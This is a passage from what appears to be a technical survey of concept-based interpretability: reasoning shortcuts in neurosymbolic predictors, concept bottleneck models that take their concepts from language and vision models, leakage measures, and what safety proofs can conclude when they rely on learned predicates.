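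Vagueness limits how exactly anyone can apply the conditions. For borderline cases, a designer could accept either value, or aim for the share of competent judges who would use the word. But vagueness doesn't justify a score that tracks a bird's head instead of its wings, because a head is clearly not a wing. Ambiguity is a more serious problem on CUB. "Has black wings" can mean that the bird in this photograph has black wings, or that its species normally does. The labels fit the second meaning, while a user who corrects the score after inspecting the photograph uses the first. A crow with white wing feathers has no correct label until the designer chooses one of these meanings.

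## Can concepts be learned wrongly while every rule is satisfied?

The detectors discussed so far learned from concept labels, so even one that responds to black heads gives the right value for "black wings" on its training photographs. Some systems learn their concepts without such labels. In a *neurosymbolic predictor*, a neural network outputs concepts, and hand-written logical rules turn these concepts into the answer. These predictors are attractive because their answers comply with the rules, such as traffic regulations. Because concept labels are expensive, developers often train the network on correct answers alone and rely on the rules to give the concepts their intended meanings.

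Rules often fail to ensure that a model learns the right meanings for its concepts. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define a *reasoning shortcut* as a case where a predictor gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts.

### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. The network looks at a camera image and outputs a probability for each of the two concepts. DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, then adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations c that lead to an answer:

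$$P(\text{stop} \mid x) = \sum_{c \,\to\, \text{stop}} P(c \mid x).$$

The car can go only when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9, the probability of "go" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

Suppose a training image shows a pedestrian and no red light, and its label is "stop". Raising the predicted probability of either "pedestrian" or "red light" brings the output closer to that label. A network that predicts "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian can therefore reach the same low loss as one that recognises pedestrians correctly.

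Counting the ways to assign a predicted combination to each true situation without changing any answer shows how much freedom the network has. The last column also requires "pedestrian" to be correct, as it would be if the training images had labels for pedestrians.

| True situation | Answer | Predictions that give this answer | Those with "pedestrian" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither (1) | neither (1) |
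| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both (3) | red light (1) |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both (3) | pedestrian, or both (2) |
| Both | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both (3) | pedestrian, or both (2) |

The choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments get every answer right. One is intended and 26 are shortcuts. With labels for pedestrians, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 remain. All four detect pedestrians correctly and differ only in what they output for "red light" when a pedestrian is present.

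A shortcut doesn't harm the car's driving as long as the rule stays the same. But suppose someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network must then predict a pedestrian in both situations that include one. In each of these, two of the three possible predictions include a pedestrian. For "red light only", all three predictions are safe, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 assignments are safe. With the other 15, the ambulance would drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian on the road.

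### How many shortcuts does a task have?

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the formal definition. Let G be the true concepts, C the predicted ones, and p\* the true distribution. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p(C | X) that makes the training answers as probable as any learnable model can, although

$$p(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X).$$

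More training on the same kind of data cannot remove a shortcut, since the model already fits the answers as well as possible.

Their counting result assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Let α be a map from true to predicted concept combinations, as in the table, and let β be the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The number of maps that get every training answer right is

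$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}.$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended map always counts, so there are N − 1 shortcuts. If the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any map, the sum simplifies to

$$N = \prod_y n_y^{\,n_y},$$

where n_y is the number of combinations that lead to answer y. For the car, this is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. Gaps in the data raise the number. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can output any of the four combinations in that situation, and N grows to 36.

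By this formula, there are no shortcuts only if every answer comes from exactly one combination of concept values. Each answer label then determines the concept labels, which is rarely the case in practice. A network that cannot learn every map may avoid shortcuts under weaker conditions.

Each of these maps always gives the same prediction for the same true concepts, but a model can also mix several maps. In DeepProbLog, any mixture of two successful maps also gets the answers right, so if there is one shortcut, there are infinitely many. A theorem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* shows that if N is 1, every model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts, provided that mixing combinations of concepts with different answers always makes the model less certain of its answer.

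The count is not a probability, because training does not pick maps at random. Whether networks really learn shortcuts is a question for experiments.

### Correct sums of misread digits

Besides DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues tested Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and the Semantic Loss, which penalizes concepts that contradict the rules but relies on a trained layer to predict the answer.

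In the first test, the networks were trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum, and the training data included all 100 possible pairs. Among the models that fitted the sums almost perfectly, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. Six different pairs add up to 5, so a network that sees both digits at once can read "2, 3" as "4, 1" and still get the sum right. When a single network read each digit separately, no model learned a shortcut. Such a network has to read both digits in a pair of 3s the same way, and since they add up to 6, it has to read each as 3.

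Reading each digit separately was not enough to ensure that the network learned the digits correctly in the second test, where training included only 16 of the 100 pairs. The sums of even digits were 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, and four similar sums used the odd digits. If the network reads a 6 as 5, it must misread every other even digit to keep the sums right: 0 as 1, 4 as 5, 8 as 7 and 2 as 3.

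The reading of 6 determines the other four even digits, and any value from 1 to 6 satisfies the equations. The odd digits also allow six readings, so there are 36 combinations in total. The paper gives 7 × 7, but its equations allow only six for each group. In 25 of the 36, all ten digits are wrong, which explains the extreme results in the first row below. The numbers are F1 scores in percent on test images.

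| Training | DeepProbLog: sums | Digits | Semantic Loss: sums | Digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| With reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| With labels for 4s and 9s | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| With labels and entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
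| With all three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

*Reconstruction* requires that a second network can redraw the image from the concepts and some information about handwriting style. The *entropy term* rewards a model for using all ten digit values about equally often.

In the third row, two of the three designs misread almost all the digits despite having labels for 4 and 9. In theory, those labels should rule out every shortcut, because reading 4 and 9 correctly determines the other eight digits. But the count covers only the best possible solutions, and training may get stuck before it reaches one.

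A third test used only the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, which allow one shortcut: reading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. These readings make every sum right, but a program that used them for a new task, multiplying the same pairs, would get 0, 1 and 0 instead of 0, 0 and 3. Models that learned from the sums alone had a digit score of 0 in all three designs, while those that learned from sums and products together scored at least 98%.

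### Driving scenes

The digit tasks are small and artificial, so Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. Each scene has labels for 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person", and for four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. By their formula, the number of maps that get every answer right has more than 900 digits. They tested DeepProbLog because it guarantees compliance with the rules.

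| Training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Encoder trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. Many of these concepts are hard to recognise, which partly explains the low concept score in the first row. Even an encoder trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3. But without concept labels, the model also assigned the same combination of concepts to many different scenes, as one would expect from a shortcut. Concept labels did not prevent this for left turns, because many scenes lacked the right labels.

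### What the remedies rule out

The car with two concepts shows what each remedy can achieve in principle:

| Remedy | Maps that remain (including the intended one) |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Reconstruction | 6 |
| Labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| A second task: stop only for pedestrians | 4 |
| Reconstruction and labels for pedestrians | 2 |
| Labels for both concepts in every situation | 1 |
| Separate processing | 1 |

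Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong. Guaranteeing correct concepts may therefore require labels for every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* mentions large pretrained models as a cheaper source of labels but warns that these models can get even basic concepts wrong.

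A *second task* works as an additional rule because a map must now get both answers right. The ambulance's answers in emergencies depend only on pedestrians, so they have the same effect as pedestrian labels. But someone has to find a suitable task and collect its labels.

*Reconstruction* prevents a network from merging different situations, because the network could not redraw them from the same concepts. For the car, each of the three situations that require a stop needs its own prediction, so 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 maps remain. One of these swaps "pedestrian only" and "red light only", so reconstruction does not rule out the most dangerous confusion. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

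*Separate processing* makes each prediction depend only on its own part of the image. If the "pedestrian" unit gets no input from the traffic light and the "red light" unit gets none from people, neither can stand in for the other, and only the intended map gets every answer right. But someone first has to find those parts. If another network does this, its "person" boxes must be correct, so part of the problem moves to that network. Separate processing can also leave shortcuts in a symmetric task. If the task is to tell whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

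### Models that report their own uncertainty

If some shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which concepts they affect. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a method called *bears*, which trains five to ten concept encoders and encourages them to find different solutions. One encoder may mistake pedestrians for red lights, and another may do the opposite. Their average is uncertain about both concepts but confident about "green light", on which they agree.

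A single network that predicts each concept independently usually cannot express this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the image shows only a pedestrian, and the network is uncertain between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". If it gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5, it also gives "neither", and therefore "go", a probability of 0.25. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one concept, whether or not it is the right one. *bears* avoids the problem by averaging whole combinations, and a newer method, NeSyDM, does so with a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step.

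People can use this uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first. It doesn't correct anything by itself, and agreement among the encoders is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Rules that hold trivially

A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never meeting its condition. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained digit classifiers without any labels for the digit 6, but with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network that never classifies an upside-down image as a 9 satisfies this rule without learning what a 6 looks like.

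| Method | Upside-down 6s not classified as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Their method writes the rules as a matrix in which every network output stands for one logical statement. If a condition has n parts with truth values w₁ to wₙ, the whole condition has the truth value

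$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i - (n-1)\Big).$$

For example, two parts with values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Takemura and Inoue argue that under this encoding, a network can satisfy the rule only by actually classifying the digit. This seems too strong. An image breaks the rule if the network classifies it as a 9 when upside down but not as a 6 when upright. The formula gives this violation a truth value of max(0, p₉ − p₆), where p₉ is the probability of a 9 for the upside-down image and p₆ that of a 6 for the upright one. Lowering p₉ removes the penalty just as well as raising p₆. The method's advantage probably comes from the path training takes, and it may not be reliable. On another collection of digits, the method recognised only 42.4% of the 6s.

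They also trained on the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which fix the readings of 0 and 1 but allow three readings of the other digits. Their method identified 41.1% of the test digits. About that share of the test digits are 0s and 1s, as expected from a shortcut that misreads all the others. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the intended reading, and accuracy rose to 68.3%. Adding 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well raised it to 99.5%.

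DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. It must have failed to learn the sums rather than learned them through a shortcut, because any model that gets these sums right also reads 0 and 1 correctly. Its result is therefore little evidence of how well it resists shortcuts.

### When the head is learned too

In a concept bottleneck model, the head learns the rules from data, so concepts without labels are even less constrained. For the car, the network can use any of the four combinations to mean "go", as long as it uses only the other three for "stop". That makes 4 × 27 = 108 maps for which some head gets every answer right.

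Some of these maps are harmless. If the network has only swapped the two names, or uses 0 for "present", a person can compare its outputs with a few labelled images and rename them. This works for only 8 of the 108 maps, including the intended one. Most of the others merge different situations or mix the two concepts, which renaming can't fix.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such models and derived conditions under which training recovers both the concepts and the head. In experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even when they combined several remedies.

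Full concept labels normally keep a concept bottleneck model from learning concepts wrongly, but only if training gives the labels enough weight. Havasi and colleagues trained a joint bird model on every concept label with a concept weight of λ = 0.01, and it still predicted the birds' concepts poorly.

### A different meaning, not an additional one

A leaky score for "red light" gives the head information about red lights and about something else. In a reasoning shortcut, the score can mean something else entirely, such as "there is a pedestrian". Hard concepts, the main protection against leakage, do not help, because a 0 or 1 can also have the wrong meaning. Fixing the head in advance does not help either, since the car's rule was fixed from the start.

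Leakage measures can also miss the problem. Suppose a network swaps the two concepts perfectly, and pedestrians and red lights are equally common. Each value then carries as much information about the answer as the true concept does, so CTL is 0. The two values are also related to each other exactly as the true concepts are, so ICL is 0 too.

Correcting a concept's value can be dangerous. When only a pedestrian is present, this network outputs 0 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "red light", and the car stops. If a passenger sees that there is no red light and sets that value to 0, both concepts are then 0 and the car drives on.

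In one respect, a shortcut like this is easier to find than a proxy feature, because the concepts are wrong on ordinary images. The swapped network gets both concepts wrong whenever exactly one of them is present, so a few hundred labelled images would reveal the swap, even though that is far too few to train on.

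## Do concepts named by language models mean what they say?

Many recent concept bottleneck models get both their concept names and labels from other AI models. A developer asks a language model such as GPT-3 to list the visible features of each class. CLIP or a similar model then scores how well each phrase matches each image, and a linear head learns to predict the class from these scores. This is practical even for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

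CLIP turns each image and each phrase into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in one common version) and scores how closely their directions match. LaBo (short for "Language in a Bottle") passes these scores directly to the head. The "label-free" model LF-CBM trains a layer on top of an ordinary image network to reproduce them. VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, and drops every concept that the detector never finds. This should remove proposals such as "loud music", which LF-CBM had used as a concept for images.

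### Why the layer may be no bottleneck

In many of these models, a concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector, and the head's output is a weighted sum of the scores. Let the image vector z have d numbers, and let concept j have the vector wⱼ, so that its score is sⱼ = wⱼ·z. Now take any linear classifier a·z + b that works directly on the image vector. If at least d of the concept vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then every vector of d numbers is a weighted sum of concept vectors. That includes a, so there are weights vⱼ with

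$$a = \sum_j v_j w_j, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_j v_j s_j = \sum_j v_j\,(w_j \cdot z) = a \cdot z.$$

A head with weights vⱼ and bias b gives exactly the same output as the direct classifier for every image, and the proof does not use the concepts' names.

Suppose image vectors have only two numbers, (z₁, z₂), and the concepts are "jurisprudentes", with the vector (1, 1), and "handle", with (1, −1). A direct classifier for "cat" computes 3z₁ + z₂. The head can reproduce it by adding twice the "jurisprudentes" score to the "handle" score, since 2(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂. In the model's explanation, "jurisprudentes" would then be the main reason for classifying the animal as a cat.

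With fewer than d concepts, the head can reach only some of the direct classifiers, but it may still come close. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound for K concept vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution. The average squared difference between the best head and a given direct classifier is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{K}{d}\Big)\lVert a \rVert^2 ,$$

where λ_max is the variance of the image vectors in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at K = d. Even fewer may be enough. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that if all the image vectors lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts allow a head to reconstruct them exactly. This remains true if each score passes through a reversible function such as tanh, provided the head can undo it.

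Wang and Paschke (2026) state a related proposition in *Concept Flow Models*. If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly from the image vectors, it can very probably still do so from the scores of random concepts, once there are on the order of d of them. The short proof above requires neither separable classes nor random vectors, and it gives an exact threshold. Wang and Paschke use the proposition mainly to compare random concepts with their own design, a tree that might first separate animals from vehicles and then cats from dogs. Each branching point has its own concepts and its own small head. They argue that a tree with m branching points would need on the order of m × d random concepts.

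The underlying weakness is that two linear layers in a row amount to a single linear layer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the *linearity problem* in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and conclude that such a model's behaviour does not depend on its concepts at all. That conclusion is too strong for small concept sets, since a head with ten concepts can only use weighted sums of ten vectors. But LaBo-style models can have thousands of concepts, far more than the 512 numbers in a CLIP vector.

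### Experiments with random words

Several groups have tested whether trained heads do what the proof shows is possible. Wang and Paschke made nonsense concepts by joining one to five random words from a list of about 500,000. They compared these with an equal number of LaBo concepts, which a language model had proposed for the classes. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that works directly on CLIP's image vectors.

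| Images | Number of concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.82% | 72.86% | 73.03% |

ImageNet is the only dataset with more concepts than numbers in the image vector, and the choice of words makes no measurable difference there. On the other datasets, the chosen concepts do better than random phrases, by 13 points on the bird dataset. This doesn't prove that their scores measure what the names describe, because phrases about beaks and feathers could simply point in directions that help to separate birds. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases, an eighth of d, were enough for about 90% accuracy,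 so a threshold of the order of d seems much higher than necessary if the aim is good accuracy rather than perfect separation.

Random phrases still have some meaning, which might help a little. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* removed that meaning by using random numbers as concept vectors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck as the number of random vectors increased, and several models with real concept names did only slightly better than the same number of random vectors. Mahinpei and colleagues' 2021 experiments with random hyperplanes on handwritten digits had given an early hint of this.

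Tapli and colleagues used strings of random letters and terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law as concepts. On ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, linear models with either set were more than 85% accurate. After they added a non-linear step to the concept encoder, accuracy with random strings was about 25 points lower than with concepts from GPT-3.

Tapli and colleagues regard the non-linear step as a guarantee that predictions depend on the concepts. The step does make the choice of words matter, but the model with GPT-3's concepts was about 85% accurate, so the one with random strings must still have identified roughly 60% of the images, compared with 1% for guessing. The tanh result also shows that a non-linear function does not by itself stop a head from recovering the image vector. Tapli and colleagues themselves call for further tests of leakage in their final models,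 whose heads also learn to imitate a classifier without concepts.

They also propose checking a concept set before training. They take the 100 highest concept scores for each image, convert them to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, out of a maximum of 4.61. The check can reject an absurd list, but it is less sensitive on birds, where the human-made attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

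### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

If a head needs many concepts to rebuild the image vector, one remedy is to allow it only a few. Srivastava and colleagues define the *number of effective concepts* (NEC) as the average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class. They penalize the head's weights during training until the NEC is close to a target, then remove the smallest weights to reach it. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a user can easily inspect five concepts.

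| Images and image network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 60.38% |
| CUB, network trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | – | 75.79% |

The limit works well with CLIP as the image network, where random concepts fall far behind. It works less well in the last row, where the image network had already learned to recognise birds. There, five random concepts per species gave 68.91%, 15 points better than LF-CBM's named concepts. Such a network probably groups its image vectors by species. The random layer also had 512 units, so training could pick the most useful few for each species.

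Limiting the number of concepts a model uses makes its explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB and kept only the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's answers and 81% of LaBo's, so a list of their top five concepts would often not account for the answer. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's answers, as expected, because that model already used about five concepts per species.

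Limiting the number of concepts doesn't limit how much information each score can carry, as Margeloiu and colleagues' single-concept x-ray models showed. VLG-CBM avoids joint training, but its concept labels still contain information about the class. For each training image, it uses Grounding DINO to look only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. Suppose the language model listed "hooked beak" for hawks but omitted it for parrots. Every parrot would then be labeled "no hooked beak", and the encoder would learn something closer to "hawk". If a concept is listed for only one class, only images of that class can be labeled positive for it. This may account for some of VLG-CBM's accuracy with five concepts.

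The structure of Wang and Paschke's tree limits each prediction to the concepts on the path to the chosen class. On CIFAR-10 their model was 91.59% accurate with about 7 effective concepts, while LaBo reached 90.93% with 58. With random phrases, the tree reached only 76.46%, compared with 89.20% for a single layer. The gap between chosen concepts and random phrases shrinks when each branching point has many concepts. On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts spread over five branching points, chosen concepts gave 72.88% and random phrases 69.61%.

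The tree also keeps plainly unrelated concepts out of a decision. For a photograph of a cat, an ordinary model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree assigns to vehicles. But the concepts on the right path can still be wrong. The tree correctly recognised the weightlifting move "clean and jerk" using the concept "child-sized cleaning tool", which Wang and Paschke suspect came from the word "clean".

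### How good are the labels?

Making the head sparse does not fix wrong concepts, so the quality of the labels has to be checked separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* did this by giving several models the same concept names that human annotators had used, so that any difference comes from the labels rather than the names. The paper reports precision (how often the model was right when it marked a concept as present) and recall (how often the model found a concept that the humans had marked), averaged over the concepts.

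| Labelling model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

LLaVA is a language model that can answer questions about images. All three did badly on Shapes3D even though its concepts are simple colours and shapes, perhaps because computer-generated pictures like these are rare in their training data. Their labels for CelebA's celebrity faces were mediocre. Grounding DINO's near-perfect agreement with the human labels on CUB is suspicious, since those labels also cover body parts that the photograph does not show. If the test followed VLG-CBM's usual procedure, the detector looked only for concepts that belong to the bird's species, which would almost guarantee high precision.

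The paper's leakage score, LEAK, sorts the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on their predicted scores. If F(ℓ) and F̂(ℓ) are the F1 scores of these two classifiers, then

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(\hat F(\ell) - F(\ell),\, 0\big), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F(\ell).$$

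Z scales the result so that its maximum is 1. The idea is that a few nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the answer poorly, so if their scores predict it well, the scores must contain other information. The tasks were to predict whether a Shapes3D image contains a red pill, whether a celebrity is male or female, and which species a bird belongs to.

| Source of concepts | Shapes3D: answer F1 | LEAK | CelebA: answer F1 | LEAK | CUB: answer F1 | LEAK |
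|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On the faces, every model predicts the answer well, and those with machine-made labels leak at least as much as the one with human labels. VLG-CBM was designed to control leakage but has a LEAK score of 0.92. This is possible because VLG-CBM limits only its head, while LEAK measures what the concept scores contain.

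The low values on CUB are weak evidence that nothing leaks. A handful of true species labels already says a great deal about the species, so predicted scores can rarely do better, whatever they contain. LF-CBM's concepts on CUB were in fact poor, with a concept AUC of 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the model with human labels, yet the two models identified the birds about equally well. (The paper's AUCs are hard to interpret in absolute terms, because random scores should give 0.5 and many of the values are lower.)

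### A head that hides bad concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows most clearly that a trained head can hide wrong concepts. In a post-hoc model, developers add the concept layer to an already trained image network, which they leave unchanged. The test images come from Elements, an artificial dataset with 36 classes in which each image shows one object, such as a red striped square. The paper compares the usual trained head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts.

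| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them randomly changed | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| LF-CBM with CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| LF-CBM with DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

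With the correct rule, VLG-CBM does hardly better than guessing, which would give about 3%, although all six models seem nearly perfect when judged only by their trained heads. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. VLG-CBM's concept accuracy is still 85% because each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so a detector that marks most concepts absent is usually right. Grounding DINO learned from photographs, which are unlike these plain shapes on white backgrounds, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary pictures.

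The second row shows that wrong labels don't always ruin a concept. Errors that are unrelated to the image network's internal values tend to cancel out in training. A labelling model makes more systematic mistakes, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, and the encoder learns these along with the concept. The paper proposes measuring how strongly label errors correlate with the network's internal values. This helps find systematic mistakes but is less useful for ranking labelling models, because Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but by far the worst result with the correct rule.

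### Concepts in text

The same pipeline works for text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class (for example, the classes of positive and negative reviews). They scored how similar each training text was to each concept using a sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors as CLIP does. They then trained a concept layer on these scores and a sparse linear head on top of it.

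Before training, they also "corrected" the scores. They set a score to 0 if it was negative or if the concept came from the list for a class other than the text's.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News (topics) | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
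| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

Sun and colleagues see the improvement as evidence that the correction repairs inaccurate scores. It does remove some mistakes, but it also adds information about the class to the concept labels. Suppose a customer loves a restaurant but mentions slow service. If "slow service" is on the list for negative reviews, the correction sets its label to 0 because the review is positive. The encoder therefore learns to predict slow service only when the customer is unhappy overall. CTL would not reveal this if a tester used the corrected labels as the true concepts, because those labels already contain information about the class.

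Sun and colleagues tested the meaning of the concepts by showing people the texts that most strongly activated a unit and asking how well those texts fitted the unit's name. People also compared explanations from different models. The ratings were about 1.5 times as high as for earlier methods. This is useful evidence that the names are roughly right, but a unit that detected angry reviews could also get high ratings under the name "slow service", since many angry reviews complain about it.

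Moreau and colleagues measured leakage in similar models for text and for news articles with pictures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed 195 concepts for the news articles, and each concept's label was the sum of its similarity to the picture and to the text. Early in training, the score for the concept "athletic performance" separated articles about technology, music and food, which have little to do with athletics. A penalty based on CTL made the three groups nearly merge. The finished model had a CTL of 0.005 and an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 0.388 and 98.1% for a label-free model. On the text-only DBpedia, CTL was 0.003, compared with 0.383.

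Theirs was also the only one of four models that kept improving as they corrected more concepts. However, the "correct" values in this test were the similarity scores. A CTL near 0 means that the model's score for "athletic performance" reveals hardly more about the topic than the similarity score does. The experiments with random phrases show that similarity scores can reveal a lot about the class for reasons unrelated to the name.

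Text concepts such as "toxic" and "harmful" are the most interesting for safety. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with a concept layer meant to detect toxic requests and let users steer the reply. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy and scored 0.91 for steerability, a measure of whether setting a concept changes the output as intended. The detection result shows that the unit agrees with the labels on texts like those in the test, and the steering result shows that the model uses the unit, but neither rules out that the unit detects a proxy for toxicity. If most toxic examples are rude, a unit that responds to insults and crude language could do well on both measures and still miss a polite request for help with poisoning someone. To check for this, a tester would need polite requests that are dangerous and rude ones that are harmless.

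## What can a safety proof conclude from a learned predicate?

Suppose an engineer has proved that a car always obeys the rule "if a pedestrian is present, brake". The car's software reads a value named "pedestrian present", which a neural network computes from a camera image. Let P mean that a pedestrian is in front of the car, P̂ that the network's output is "yes", and B that the car brakes. The proof shows that P̂ implies B. To conclude that P implies B, which is what protects people on the road, the engineer also needs P to imply P̂, meaning that the network never misses a pedestrian. Nobody can prove this from the car's code, because it depends on cameras, weather and people.

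The proof is still useful. The car always brakes when the output is "yes", so if it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the network must have missed that pedestrian. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{not } B \mid P) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{not } \hat P \mid P).$$

If a proof shows that a car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian, the chance that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian is at most the detector's miss rate. The engineer then only has to measure the detector, not the whole car. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the proof cannot guarantee a failure rate lower than that.

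### Rules, learned components and auditors

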